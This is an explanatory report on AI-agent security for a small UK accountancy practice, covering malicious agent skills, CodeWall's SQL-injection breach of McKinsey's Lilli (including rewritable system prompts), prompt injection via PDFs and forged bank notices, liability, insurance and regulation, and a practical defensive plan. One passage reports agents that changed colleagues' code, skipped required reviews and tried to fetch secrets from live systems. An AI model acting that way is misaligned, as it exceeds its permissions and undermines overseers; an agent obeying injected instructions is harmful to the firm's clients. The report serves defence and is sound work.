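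A small firm may use LiteLLM without knowing it, because other packages for building agents install it automatically. The accountancy practice would have to ask its software supplier whether its software includes LiteLLM.

### What ESET found in almost 900,000 skills

A *skill* is an add-on that tells an agent how to do a particular task, and it may include scripts for the agent to run. Public websites offer them in very large numbers. ESET (2026), a security company, published the most widely quoted count in its threat report for the first half of 2026. The counts rose as follows between March and May, with percentages worked out from ESET's rounded figures:

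| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skills scanned | 60,000 | Almost 900,000 |
| Suspicious | About 10,000 (17%) | Over 25,000 (3%) |
| Malicious | About 600 (1%) | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |

The number of malicious skills grew fivefold, while their share of all scanned skills fell by about two-thirds. The share may have fallen because most new skills were harmless, or because ESET first scanned the places where it expected to find malicious ones.

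The report doesn't formally define "suspicious" or "malicious", but the page for ESET's free checking tool, *Is this AI skill safe to install?*, explains similar verdicts. A skill is *suspicious* if ESET found no definite malicious behaviour but found warning signs, such as an obscure author, unclear permissions or risky dependencies. The other verdict, *not safe*, means the skill could expose the user's workspace, credentials or sensitive data. Such a skill may contain malicious code, risky instructions, phishing or signs of tampering. ESET probably used similar criteria for the report, though it doesn't confirm this.

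The "malicious" group is broader than the word suggests, since it includes hacking tools that security testers may use legitimately. It also includes a skill that reads the user's Gemini API key to assess videos. ESET blocked this skill because its author could later change it to steal the key, though an earlier ESET article listed what appears to be the same skill among its "gray areas". *Suspicious* and *malicious* are thus one company's judgements, and ESET sells protection against the skills it counts. *Technical Report* (2026), from other researchers, sorts threats from skills into eight categories, and its scanner relies partly on language models to recognise them.

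Some skills are clearly malicious. ESET found a weather skill that fetched forecasts while stealing session tokens and API keys. VirusTotal (2026) examined skills that looked harmless, such as finance trackers, but whose setup instructions included downloading and running an outside program. One contained almost no code, so no antivirus engine flagged it.

ESET points out that a skill's developer can make it malicious for a day and then change it back, so checking it once may not be enough. All these figures are counts of skills on offer, so they are weak evidence of how many firms installed a malicious one, and even weaker evidence of how many lost anything.

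### The McKinsey Lilli case

Lilli is an AI platform that the consultancy McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees. It relied on models from outside providers, including OpenAI, but the flaw that exposed it was in McKinsey's own software. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March 2026, describes how the security start-up's AI agent got in without a password:

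1. The agent found public documentation listing over 200 addresses where programs could send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two of them required no login.
2. One of the 22 saved users' searches in a database. McKinsey's developers had parameterised the search text, the standard protection against SQL injection. But their software put the names of the data fields directly into the SQL command.
3. The database's error messages repeated those names. Over 15 attempts, the agent used the messages to work out the structure of the command, until real data came back.

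CodeWall says that this took two hours, and its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that it cost $20 in tokens. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, considers the flaw credible but questions whether two hours was enough to get full access to the database, since extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow. He also complains that CodeWall doesn't separate what its agent could have reached from what it read or took. Separated in that way, the claims look like this:

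| | CodeWall's claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 3.68 million passages from retrieval documents, and the system prompts | McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability, but has not publicly confirmed the numbers |
| Read | Some live data, including an employee identifier and employees' search histories | CodeWall's word; it published no samples |
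| Taken in bulk | No clear claim; CodeWall says it accessed only the minimum needed to confirm the flaws | No public evidence |
| Changed | Nothing; CodeWall says it could have rewritten the system prompts | No demonstration |

McKinsey said it had fixed the flaw within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or any other unauthorised party. This doesn't necessarily contradict CodeWall, because an employee's identifier and search history may not count as client data. Price also says McKinsey's staff read and amended the post before publication. That makes outright invention unlikely, but it doesn't mean McKinsey endorsed the figures, and CodeWall had a product to promote.

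This was more serious than an ordinary database leak because the same database held Lilli's system prompts, and CodeWall says the flaw allowed writing as well as reading. An attacker could have changed Lilli's instructions for every consultant with one command, for instance to skew its financial advice or remove its safeguards. CodeWall claims that such a change "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, since a firm that logs database changes or keeps old versions of its prompts might well notice.

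The accountancy practice's system prompt is only as safe as the place where the practice's software stores it, even though the IT consultant wrote the prompt and it contains no text from outsiders. If a supplier keeps the prompt in a database alongside client messages, a flaw like the one found in Lilli could let a stranger rewrite it.

### Extracting prompts, private data and model behaviour

An attacker who can only ask a model questions may still be able to extract information from it. Whether this harms the deploying firm or the provider depends on what the attacker extracts.

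A visitor to a firm's chatbot can try to get it to repeat its **system prompt**, which is the firm's instructions to it. A leak usually does little harm, because most system prompts contain nothing secret. The harm can be serious if the prompt contains a password, an API key or a confidential rule, such as the largest discount the chatbot may offer. A firm should assume that customers will eventually read its system prompt.

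**Private data** is the most serious loss for the deploying firm and its clients, as when an attacker steals payroll details through hidden lines in a PDF.

Fine-tuning can also leak private data, because a model can memorise some of its training examples and repeat them later. If the practice fine-tuned a model on client emails, no file permission would stop the model from revealing one client's details to another. A leak from a model's original training data is mainly a problem for the provider and the people whose details appear in it, but it becomes the firm's problem if staff used a chat service that trains on what customers submit.

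**Model behaviour** can be copied through model extraction. This mainly harms the provider, because the copy can imitate part of what the provider spent a great deal of money to build. The practice rents the same model as thousands of other customers, so it loses nothing it owns. A firm that has fine-tuned a model for its own product has more to lose, since a competitor could copy what makes the product different.

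Model extraction can affect even a firm that owns no model. Extraction requires many questions, and a thief could send them using the firm's stolen key, leaving the firm with the bill and perhaps a suspended account. An attacker could also use the resulting imitation to develop prompt injections where the provider can't see the failed attempts. Injections often carry over from one model to another, so some that work on the imitation would probably work on the original.

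## What losses follow, and who pays for them?

A firm that deploys a third-party model will probably bear most of the cost of a successful attack. Providers' standard terms limit what they owe customers, data-protection law keeps the firm responsible for the personal data it handles, and insurers wrote many of their policies before firms began using agents. Few losses from attacks on AI deployments have become public, so there is better evidence of who would pay than of how much victims have paid.

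### How an attack turns into a bill

In the example of the false notice about Harlow Timber's bank details, suppose the accountancy practice is in the UK and a partner who trusts the agent's advice releases £40,000 from a client's bank account to the fraudster. The practice pays a specialist £15,000 to find out how the false details got in and whether the agent used them elsewhere. The client leaves, taking £6,000 a year in fees. These invented figures total £61,000 in the first year, about a third of which is the investigation and lost fees.

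If hidden text in a PDF gets the agent to send out payroll details, no money goes missing at first, but the practice has to pay for an investigation, legal advice and notifying the people affected, some of whom may later claim compensation. If an attack corrupts records, staff have to spend time correcting them. The work grows the longer nobody notices, because the practice may have filed tax returns based on those records.

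Even a failed attack can be expensive if it interrupts work. While the practice investigates, it may switch off the agent and have staff do the work by hand. A client who misses a tax deadline as a result may expect the practice to pay the penalty. An attacker who uses a stolen API key runs up a usage bill, which a working spending cap limits.

### Which losses have actually happened

The best-known cases differ in whether anyone lost anything, and in whether an attack on an AI deployment was the cause:

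| Case | Known cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Freysa (2024) | About $47,000 | A participant talked an AI agent into paying out, in a public contest set up for that purpose |
| Salesloft Drift (2025) | No reliable total | Thieves took data from customers of an AI chat agent, using stolen tokens |
| EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent, Reprompt | No known victims | Researchers demonstrated flaws in widely used products |
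| McKinsey's Lilli (2026) | No known loss | A security company got into a live system and reported the flaw |
| Air Canada's chatbot (2022) | C$812 | The chatbot gave a customer wrong information, with no attacker involved |
| Marks & Spencer (2025) | About £300 million in profit | Attackers stopped the retailer's online orders for weeks, without attacking an AI deployment |

The Marks & Spencer figure comes from *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by Miller, the technology chief of the AI security company HelmGuard. He also mentions the theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Both attacks reportedly came through a third party, so they are relevant to any firm that depends on suppliers, but they are poor evidence of what an attack on a firm's AI agent would cost.

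Miller reports near misses with his company's agents. The agents changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and in one case tried to fetch secrets from live systems. HelmGuard's defences stopped that attempt, and Miller describes none of the behaviour as malicious. A firm that doesn't monitor its agents might never learn of such an event, and would then struggle to prove to an insurer or a court what had happened.

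### What the provider's terms leave to the customer

The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 capped the provider's liability, in most cases, at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. They also excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. Providers revise their terms and large customers negotiate their own, so the terms that apply to a particular firm may differ.

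If the practice pays £300 a month for the model, the cap is

12 × £300 = £3,600

This is about 6% of the £61,000 loss. The practice would probably recover less, because it would first have to show that the provider broke the contract. Neither company promised that its model would be accurate or resist every injection. The exclusion of lost profits would also rule out a claim for the fees lost when the client left.

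Both companies offered an *indemnity*, a promise to cover certain claims that others bring against the customer. It mainly covered intellectual property claims, such as a publisher's claim that the model's output copied its text. It would not help with stolen payroll details or a false payment. Customers in turn had to indemnify the provider against some claims, including certain ones over material they submitted.

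The terms made customers responsible for what happens under their accounts, so the practice pays for any charges run up with a stolen key unless the provider agrees to waive them. Customers also had to check outputs before relying on them, so a partner who copies an account number from the agent's answer without checking it would have a weak case against the provider.

Many small firms have no contract with the model's provider because they buy a product from a software company that has one. The software company's terms determine what the firm can recover. Even a generous liability cap may be worth little if an attack like the one on Drift hits hundreds of the company's customers at once, since a small supplier could run out of money before paying them all. Courts can refuse to enforce some exclusions of liability, depending on which country's law governs the contract, but a lawsuit may cost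 a ten-person practice more than it could win.

### Data-protection duties

A firm that uses a third party's AI model is still responsible for protecting personal data. In techUK's *AI is changing online shopping. Is cyber security keeping pace?*, the law firm Gowling WLG explains that the UK GDPR, the country's data-protection law, requires organisations to use appropriate technical and organisational measures. It advises firms to know which third parties can reach their systems or customer information, and to have suitable security and incident-response terms in place.

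The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes the same view of AI in online advertising. According to a summary of an ICO report in the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, LLMs and agents create no new data-protection obligations in online advertising, but they change how organisations must meet the existing ones. Organisations remain accountable for decisions made by AI and must check their supply chains. The report covers only advertising, but there is no obvious reason why an accountancy practice would have a lighter duty.

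The practice's duties after a leak depend on its role. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf. An accountant is usually a controller when giving professional advice, but may be a processor when running a client's payroll. A controller must report a breach to the ICO within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A processor must tell the controller of any breach without undue delay.

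People who suffer harm can claim compensation from either the firm or its supplier, unless the one they claim against can show that it was not in any way responsible. A firm that pays the full amount can try to recover the supplier's share, although the supplier may point to the liability cap in its contract. The ICO can also fine suppliers directly. In March 2025 it fined Advanced Computer Software Group £3.07 million over a 2022 ransomware attack on systems it ran for health services and other customers. The fine goes to the state, so it does not compensate the supplier's customers.

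### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* settles

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Another page on the website stated the opposite, and the airline refused to pay.

In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt, a customer, C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to doubt one part of the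 website more than another.

If the practice's agent tells a client to use the wrong account, "the AI said it" is therefore unlikely to work as a defence. But the decision came from a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings don't bind courts elsewhere or even other tribunals in the province. The case also concerned a simple error with no attacker involved.

An attack raises questions that did not arise in Moffatt. A client who loses money because a stranger manipulated the agent would probably have to show that the practice failed to take reasonable care. The practice could argue that no known defence stops every injection, but the client could reply that this was a good reason not to let the agent send mail unchecked. The client's argument seems stronger, particularly since the practice chose the agent's permissions. Unlike Moffatt, a fraudster who tricks a chatbot into promising a refund can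 hardly claim to have relied on the promise in good faith.

### The EU AI Act and overlapping rules

The EU's AI Act can apply to a firm outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. Most of a deployer's duties concern systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for recruitment or judging people's creditworthiness. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Under a July 2026 change to the law, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

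An agent that answers questions about invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk. The practice would have these duties if it also used AI to screen job applicants. Lighter transparency duties, such as labelling realistic fake images and recordings, apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) warns that providers and deployers of agents may face several EU and UK laws at once, depending on what the agent does, where it operates and who uses it. A bank, for instance, may have to comply with DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, as well as the GDPR and the AI Act. It may then have to report one attack to several authorities.

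In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that would give each country a single entry point for such reports, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before negotiations could start.

### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

At the start of December 2026, the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still not law. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* describes it as a reform of the 2018 security rules for essential and digital services. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Bill will bring data centres and managed IT providers under the rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government was planning a further amendment that would commit it to reviewing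 whether the rules should cover government services.

The UK government proposed the provision on AI on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow, so important details are still undecided.

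Commentators disagree about how far the provision reaches. Miller describes it as a power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. He considers this too weak because, he argues, a firm that never monitored its agent had no oversight to lose. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, considers the provision very broad, with powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Both could be partly right if the power extends to many companies but applies only after certain incidents.

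It is also unclear whether the provision would cover a prompt injection. The injected instructions might make the practice's agent send out payroll details using only the permissions the practice gave it. A lawyer could call this a loss of control because a stranger directed the agent, or argue that the software worked as designed. According to Miller, the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the provision would cover, and the minister said he might need to answer in writing.

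None of these descriptions mentions compensation for victims, so the Bill will probably do little to change who pays. It is unlikely to cover a ten-person accountancy practice directly, but Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* expects firms outside its scope to notice its effects through the demands of customers and insurers. Some critics want the law to go further. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee found the Bill lacked necessary security standards.

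A separate reform might make it easier to claim against the supplier of a faulty AI system. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin explain that the proposals would also clarify liability for defects that arise after supply, including through updates. Where evidence is exceptionally hard to get, a court could presume a defect unless the supplier disproved it. That could matter a good deal in claims over AI models, whose behaviour even their providers often can't explain. But the 1987 Act covers injury and damage to private property, so without a wider change the practice still couldn't use it to recover a false payment.

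### Getting the money back from a bank

The bank may refund the stolen payment before anyone makes an insurance claim. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many victims who are tricked into sending money through the two main domestic payment systems, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers individuals, small charities, and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a low turnover.

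The accountancy practice has ten staff, so it would be just too large to qualify for the scheme if the money came from its own account. The client whose £40,000 went to the fraudster might qualify if its business is small enough. The bank can refuse a claim from a business that was grossly negligent, and it may dispute whether the scheme covers a payment that an accountant released on the client's behalf.

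### Which insurance policy might pay

Four common kinds of business insurance could be relevant, though their wording varies a great deal:

- *Cyber insurance* usually pays for investigating an attack, restoring data, notifying people and defending claims over leaked data. It may also replace income lost while systems are down.
- *Crime insurance* covers stolen money, often with a much lower limit for payments that staff made because someone deceived them.
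- *Professional liability insurance*, usually called professional indemnity in the UK, covers clients' claims that the firm did its work negligently.
- *General liability insurance* mainly covers injury, property damage and a few other harms such as defamation.

These policies can leave an AI attack uncovered. Many cyber policies pay only after unauthorised access or a "security failure". In a prompt injection, the attacker never logs in and the agent uses access that the firm gave it, so an insurer could argue that there was no unauthorised access.

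American courts have struggled with a similar problem in ordinary email fraud. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), a fraudster posing as a supplier asked the oil company Apache to change the supplier's bank details and emailed a letter to support the request. An Apache employee confirmed the change by calling the number on the letter, and the company sent about $7 million to the wrong account. A federal appeals court held that Apache's computer-fraud insurance didn't cover the loss, because the email was only incidental to the payments.

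Two years later, in *Medidata v. Federal Insurance*, another federal appeals court reached the opposite result over a loss of about $4.8 million. Criminals had made their emails appear to come from Medidata's president, and the court decided that this manipulated the company's email system itself.

The Harlow Timber fraud closely resembles the Apache case, except that the false notice also misled an AI agent. The practice could argue that the fraudster manipulated its computer system, as in Medidata. The insurer could reply that a partner chose to pay. These American decisions don't bind a British court, and neither involved AI, so the outcome would depend heavily on the policy's exact wording.

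### Why some insurers exclude AI

Many existing insurance policies don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders to argue over cover after a loss. Some insurers want to end the uncertainty by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many US insurers, made three optional generative-AI exclusions available from January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and the third applies to liability for products and completed work.

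These exclusions apply to general liability insurance, which would rarely pay for stolen data or a false payment anyway. The accountancy practice has more reason to worry about an exclusion that the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted for professional liability and some other policies. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, and could stop the policy from paying the client's £40,000 claim because the partner relied on an AI agent's advice.

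Insurers worry most that many customers could suffer losses at the same time. An insurer can cover thousands of firms against fire because fires rarely hit many of them in the same year. But if thousands of firms use the same model, one successful prompt injection or faulty update could affect a large share of them at once. Insurers also point out that nobody can fully explain why a model took a particular action, and that they have few past claims to base prices on.

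Policyholders and their lawyers object that AI exclusions in insurance policies are too broad. AI is now part of ordinary mail, accounting and search software, so an insurer could find some use of it behind almost any loss. A firm might pay the same premium as before and discover after an attack that it had much less cover. These critics also argue that insurers already pay when an employee makes a careless mistake, and shouldn't refuse to pay only because the employee relied on software.

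Insurers worry that one widespread failure could cause many losses at once. That is a good reason to limit their total payout for such a failure, but a much weaker reason to refuse a claim from a single firm after a fraudster tricks its AI agent. An exclusion for any use of AI removes cover in both cases.

### Policies that cover AI expressly

Other insurers see an opportunity to sell cover for AI risks. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition began adding wording to its policies that extends the definition of a security failure to include failures caused by AI. This could help a policyholder claim for a prompt injection sent by email, because it would have less need to argue that the email counts as unauthorised access.

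Some insurance covers a model's poor performance. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays certain legal claims and damages if an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, for example if a chatbot's answers fall from 95% correct to 85%. This could help a firm if a provider's update made the model worse. It might not help after an attack, because a small share of injections succeed even against the best models, so a successful one doesn't necessarily mean that the model's performance has dropped.

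The accountancy practice would therefore need to know which events each of its policies covers, even if one has "AI" in its name. Suppose its professional liability and cyber policies each have an excess of £5,000, the part of a claim that the practice pays itself. In the Harlow Timber example, the practice would then bear:

| Outcome | Stolen payment | Investigation | Lost fees | Total borne by the practice |
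|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank refunds the client and the cyber insurer pays | £0 | £5,000 | £6,000 | £11,000 |
| The bank refuses, but both insurers pay | £5,000 | £5,000 | £6,000 | £16,000 |
| The bank and both insurers refuse | £40,000 | £15,000 | £6,000 | £61,000 |

The last row assumes that the client recovers the full £40,000 from the practice. If the practice successfully denied negligence, the client would bear that £40,000.

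## What should a small firm do to deploy AI safely?

A small firm usually has no security staff, buys its software ready-made and is too small a customer to negotiate terms. An accountancy practice, for example, can't redesign its AI agent or test it against skilled attackers. But it decides what the agent can access, which settings to use and which features to leave off, and those decisions largely determine how much an attacker could gain.

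Few firms seem to have security measures for AI. The UK government's main source on this is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which collected answers between August and December 2025. According to a summary of the results, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those, or about 7% of all businesses, had security measures to manage its risks. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a firm that is only considering AI may not need such measures yet.

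The share of businesses with ten or more employees that use AI almost tripled between late September 2023 and June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics. The practice is just large enough to be included in these figures, but most UK businesses are smaller.

techUK picked out two other results from the government survey. Almost half of businesses considered AI irrelevant to them at present, and only one in ten reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. The supplier figure is the more worrying one, since a firm that rents its AI depends on suppliers for much of its security. Some owners who consider AI irrelevant may also not know that their staff use it.

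Small firms also still face ordinary attacks. In the same survey, 42% of micro businesses and 46% of small ones reported a breach, and phishing was the most common attack. In an open letter to business leaders, UK ministers wrote that most successful attacks exploit outdated software, weak passwords or missing backups. They recommend Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. The practice should put these basics in place first, because limits on an agent are of little use if a criminal can log in as a partner.

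### Four guides and whom they address

Four recent guides cover this ground, but their authors had different readers in mind.

| Guide | Written for | Position on agents | Most useful to the practice for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand's small-business guide | Owners and staff who use cloud-based AI tools | Doesn't discuss them | Rules for staff and data |
| Cyber Readiness Institute, March 2026 | Small and medium-sized businesses, including those with no technical staff | Use them, with a person approving high-risk actions | Questions for suppliers |
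| Six national agencies, April 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Rules on permissions and approval |
| UK NCSC's interim advice, August 2026 | Mainly organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents | Match the controls to the agent's autonomy and the possible harm | Network limits and the off switch |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence for small business* is the easiest to follow. Its nine-point checklist covers questions such as what information staff may share with a tool, who owns the data and how to handle an incident. A firm whose staff only use a chat service could work through it in an afternoon. The practice would still need advice on its agent's permissions.

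The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026) fills much of that gap. The institute, a non-profit that helps small businesses with security, wants firms to govern agents rather than avoid them. However, some of the paper's ten steps are unrealistic without technical help. For example, it recommends monitoring each agent in real time against a baseline of normal behaviour, which nobody at the practice has time to do.

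The six agencies' guidance, which the NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, is much more demanding. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend, among many other measures, that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. This advice suits a power company or a software developer. The accountancy practice can use the principles but can't implement most of the measures.

The NCSC published its interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that formal guidance will eventually replace it. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, says the advice is for system designers and operators in organisations of all sizes. A small firm that buys its agent is therefore more likely to get this advice through its software supplier than directly.

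### Should a firm use agents only for low-risk tasks?

The six agencies' restriction to non-sensitive tasks would rule out most of what the practice bought its agent to do. Almost everything in an accountant's files is sensitive, so the agent could do little more than book meetings and answer questions about opening hours.

There is a reasonable case for going further. The Cyber Readiness Institute points out that agents let small firms automate multi-step work without hiring anyone. Leaving that work to people also carries risk, since a tired employee can believe a false bank notice, as an employee of the oil company Apache did. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" even in work as sensitive as cyber defence, though it repeated its warning about their autonomy.

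But unlike an employee, who usually makes a mistake once, an agent may follow a planted instruction every time it reads the document containing it. The practice would also struggle to notice the attack and recover its losses. The agencies' caution seems right for anything an agent does without a person checking.

An agent can do a low-risk task with high-risk access. The practice's agent, for example, has access to every client's files even when it is only telling one client whether an invoice has been paid. The agencies also recommend grading an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval for high-impact ones. They would hardly need to recommend this if they expected everyone to follow the restriction strictly.

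The NCSC has reached a similar compromise for cyber defence. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes the NCSC's framework for finding the lowest-risk actions to automate, which are often those that advise a person and change nothing directly. In the accountancy practice, the agent would look things up and write drafts, and staff would send the emails and make the payments. This still allows the agent more than the agencies advise, because it reads confidential papers. It is defensible only if the agent can read few papers at a time and has no easy way to send them out.

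Sometimes the practice doesn't need an agent. The six agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value steps. If many clients ask whether their invoices have been paid, the accounting package may be able to notify them automatically.

### How much may the agent do alone?

The NCSC's advice begins with how much autonomy an agent needs. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes three arrangements:

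- With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each action before it happens.
- With a *human on the loop*, a person watches and can intervene.
- With a *human out of the loop*, the agent acts without human review.

The practice currently has a human in the loop for payments but not for routine replies. Having a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and can step in, would suit a company with a control room. In a ten-person practice, nobody will really be watching, so the partners should treat that arrangement as leaving the agent unsupervised.

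The NCSC also suggests running trials during office hours and moving to nights and weekends only once the controls have proved effective. The practice could switch its agent off outside office hours, and the only drawback would be slower replies.

### A 16-hour plan for the practice

The steps below are in rough order of protection per hour of work. The order and the hours are estimates for this imaginary practice, since nobody has measured how many attacks each step would prevent. The IT consultant would work some of the hours.

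| Step | Hours to set up | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List all AI tools | 2 | Access that nobody knew about |
| 2. Remove unneeded access | 3 | What any attack can reach |
| 3. Give the agent its own account | 2 | Harm from a stolen login; confusion over who did what |
| 4. Approve payments outside the chat | 1, plus a call for each new or changed payee | False payments |
| 5. Restrict destinations | 2 | Where stolen data can go |
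| 6. Cap spending | 1 | Bills from a stolen key or a runaway agent |
| 7. Keep logs | 2, plus 15 minutes a week | Time before anyone notices |
| 8. Test the off switch | 1 | Time before the agent stops |
| 9. Rehearse an incident | 2 | Mistakes under pressure |

**The list** helps the partners identify access to remove, but it doesn't protect the firm by itself. The Cyber Readiness Institute recommends recording each agent's purpose, main users and access to systems and data. The IT consultant can check which outside apps have permission to open the firm's mail and files, and a partner can look for AI subscriptions in card statements.

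The partners also need to ask staff what they use, and should promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering. Suppose they learn that two people paste client letters into personal chat accounts, and that a meeting-transcription tool can read a partner's whole mailbox. If the practice only banned the chat accounts, staff would probably keep using them in secret because they save time. It would do better to pay for a business account, switch off training on its data, and write half a page on what staff must not paste in. The Australian guide also recommends removing or changing personal details before pasting text in.

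**Removing access** is the most valuable step because it limits every kind of attack, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. The firm disconnects the transcription tool from the mailbox. It moves payroll files and identity documents to a folder that the agent can't open, and has the agent save new attachments to an incoming folder that the agent doesn't search. The firm also switches off web search and memory. In the accounting package, the agent can still read ledgers but can no longer create or edit payments.

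The agent also loses permission to send mail. Some mail services let an administrator give software permission to write drafts but not send them. If the practice's service doesn't, the agent can show its suggested reply in a separate window for staff to copy.

**A separate account** is necessary because a partner connected the agent using their own login, so it may have all of that partner's access. The new account can open only the shared mailbox and the current year's client files. If something odd appears in the records, the practice can tell whether the agent or the partner did it, and can switch off the agent without locking out the partner. The NCSC also prefers credentials that expire quickly, but the practice's software supplier probably controls how long they last.

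The firm has to approve payments in a system that the agent can't write to, so the partner approves them in the bank's own app and compares each account number with the payee record. The phone check before any change to that record takes a few minutes, but it would have stopped the Harlow Timber fraud.

Telling the agent in its system prompt to ask before paying anyone would be a much weaker safeguard, even without an attack. The NCSC warns that an agent on a long task can lose important constraints when its software compresses the context window. The six agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

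### The four levels of network access

*Restricting destinations* means limiting which computers the agent can contact. The NCSC recommends running every agent in a *sandbox*, a contained environment that controls what it can reach. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out the NCSC's four levels of network access:

1. The agent can contact anything on the internet.
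2. The agent can contact only destinations on an approved list.
3. The agent can contact only the AI model's own service.
4. The agent has no external access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

The practice's agent was effectively at level 1 while it could search the web. Level 2 suits it best, with a list containing the mail service, the file store, the accounting package and the model provider's API. At level 3, the agent couldn't reach the mailbox. That level would suit a job such as summarising documents that someone has copied into the sandbox. Level 4 would require the practice to run a model itself.

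Level 2 stops a read-only agent from contacting an attacker's website directly. Heaton, whose company sells AI advice, says this closes the route by which such an agent leaks data, but EchoLeak got data out through a permitted Microsoft Teams address. An approved mail service will also deliver a message to anyone, so the practice needs to limit recipients as well as websites.

Limits on what an agent can do have to be enforced outside the model. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, considers it mandatory to block an agent's outgoing connections except to known-good destinations. It recommends using operating system controls, which also cover any other program the agent starts. If the agent runs on the supplier's computers, the firm can't set these controls and has to ask the supplier about them. The NCSC also recommends several layers of isolation, because an agent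 may find a weakness in its own sandbox.

### Spending, logs and the off switch

The practice normally pays £300 a month for the model, so a cap of £450 leaves room for a busy January. Besides limiting the bill from a stolen key, the cap protects against another risk. The Cyber Readiness Institute warns that attackers can trick an agent into carrying out thousands of tasks, which could produce a huge bill. If the supplier charges a fixed subscription, the practice can skip this step.

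The IT consultant switches on the logs that the mail service, the file store and the accounting package already offer, and checks how long each one keeps them. The agent's account must not be able to delete these logs. The NCSC also recommends keeping the agent's own transcripts, which show what it read before it acted.

Nobody at the practice will read every record, and an attack may look normal in any single one. Whoever does the weekly check should therefore look for records that don't match, such as the agent opening a client's file when that client hadn't written in. Other warning signs are drafts addressed to someone new and any attempt to open the payroll folder.

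Turner quotes the NCSC's advice that a firm should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Stopping the AI program may not be enough, because its connections can stay open. A partner should rehearse the full shutdown at a quiet time: pause the agent in the supplier's settings, disable its account, withdraw its permissions in each connected system, cancel the API key, and then send a test email to check that the agent doesn't process it. An access token can keep working until it expires, so the IT consultant should check again a few hours later. If only the supplier can cancel the key, the firm needs a phone number that the supplier answers at weekends.

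The rehearsal could use the Harlow Timber case. A client calls on a Tuesday because Harlow is chasing an invoice that the practice paid on Friday. The partners talk through who phones the bank, who switches off the agent, how to identify other work that relied on the false notice, and who tells the client, the insurer and, if personal data leaked, the regulator. They also check whether staff could handle the mail by hand for a week.

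If money has left the account, the partners should call the bank first, because the chance of stopping the payment falls quickly. The Australian guide tells businesses to contact the AI vendor first about problems with an AI tool, which makes sense when the tool is faulty. The partners should keep the phone numbers on paper in case they have to shut down the mailbox, and repeat the rehearsal when the agent gains new abilities.

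### The blast radius before and after

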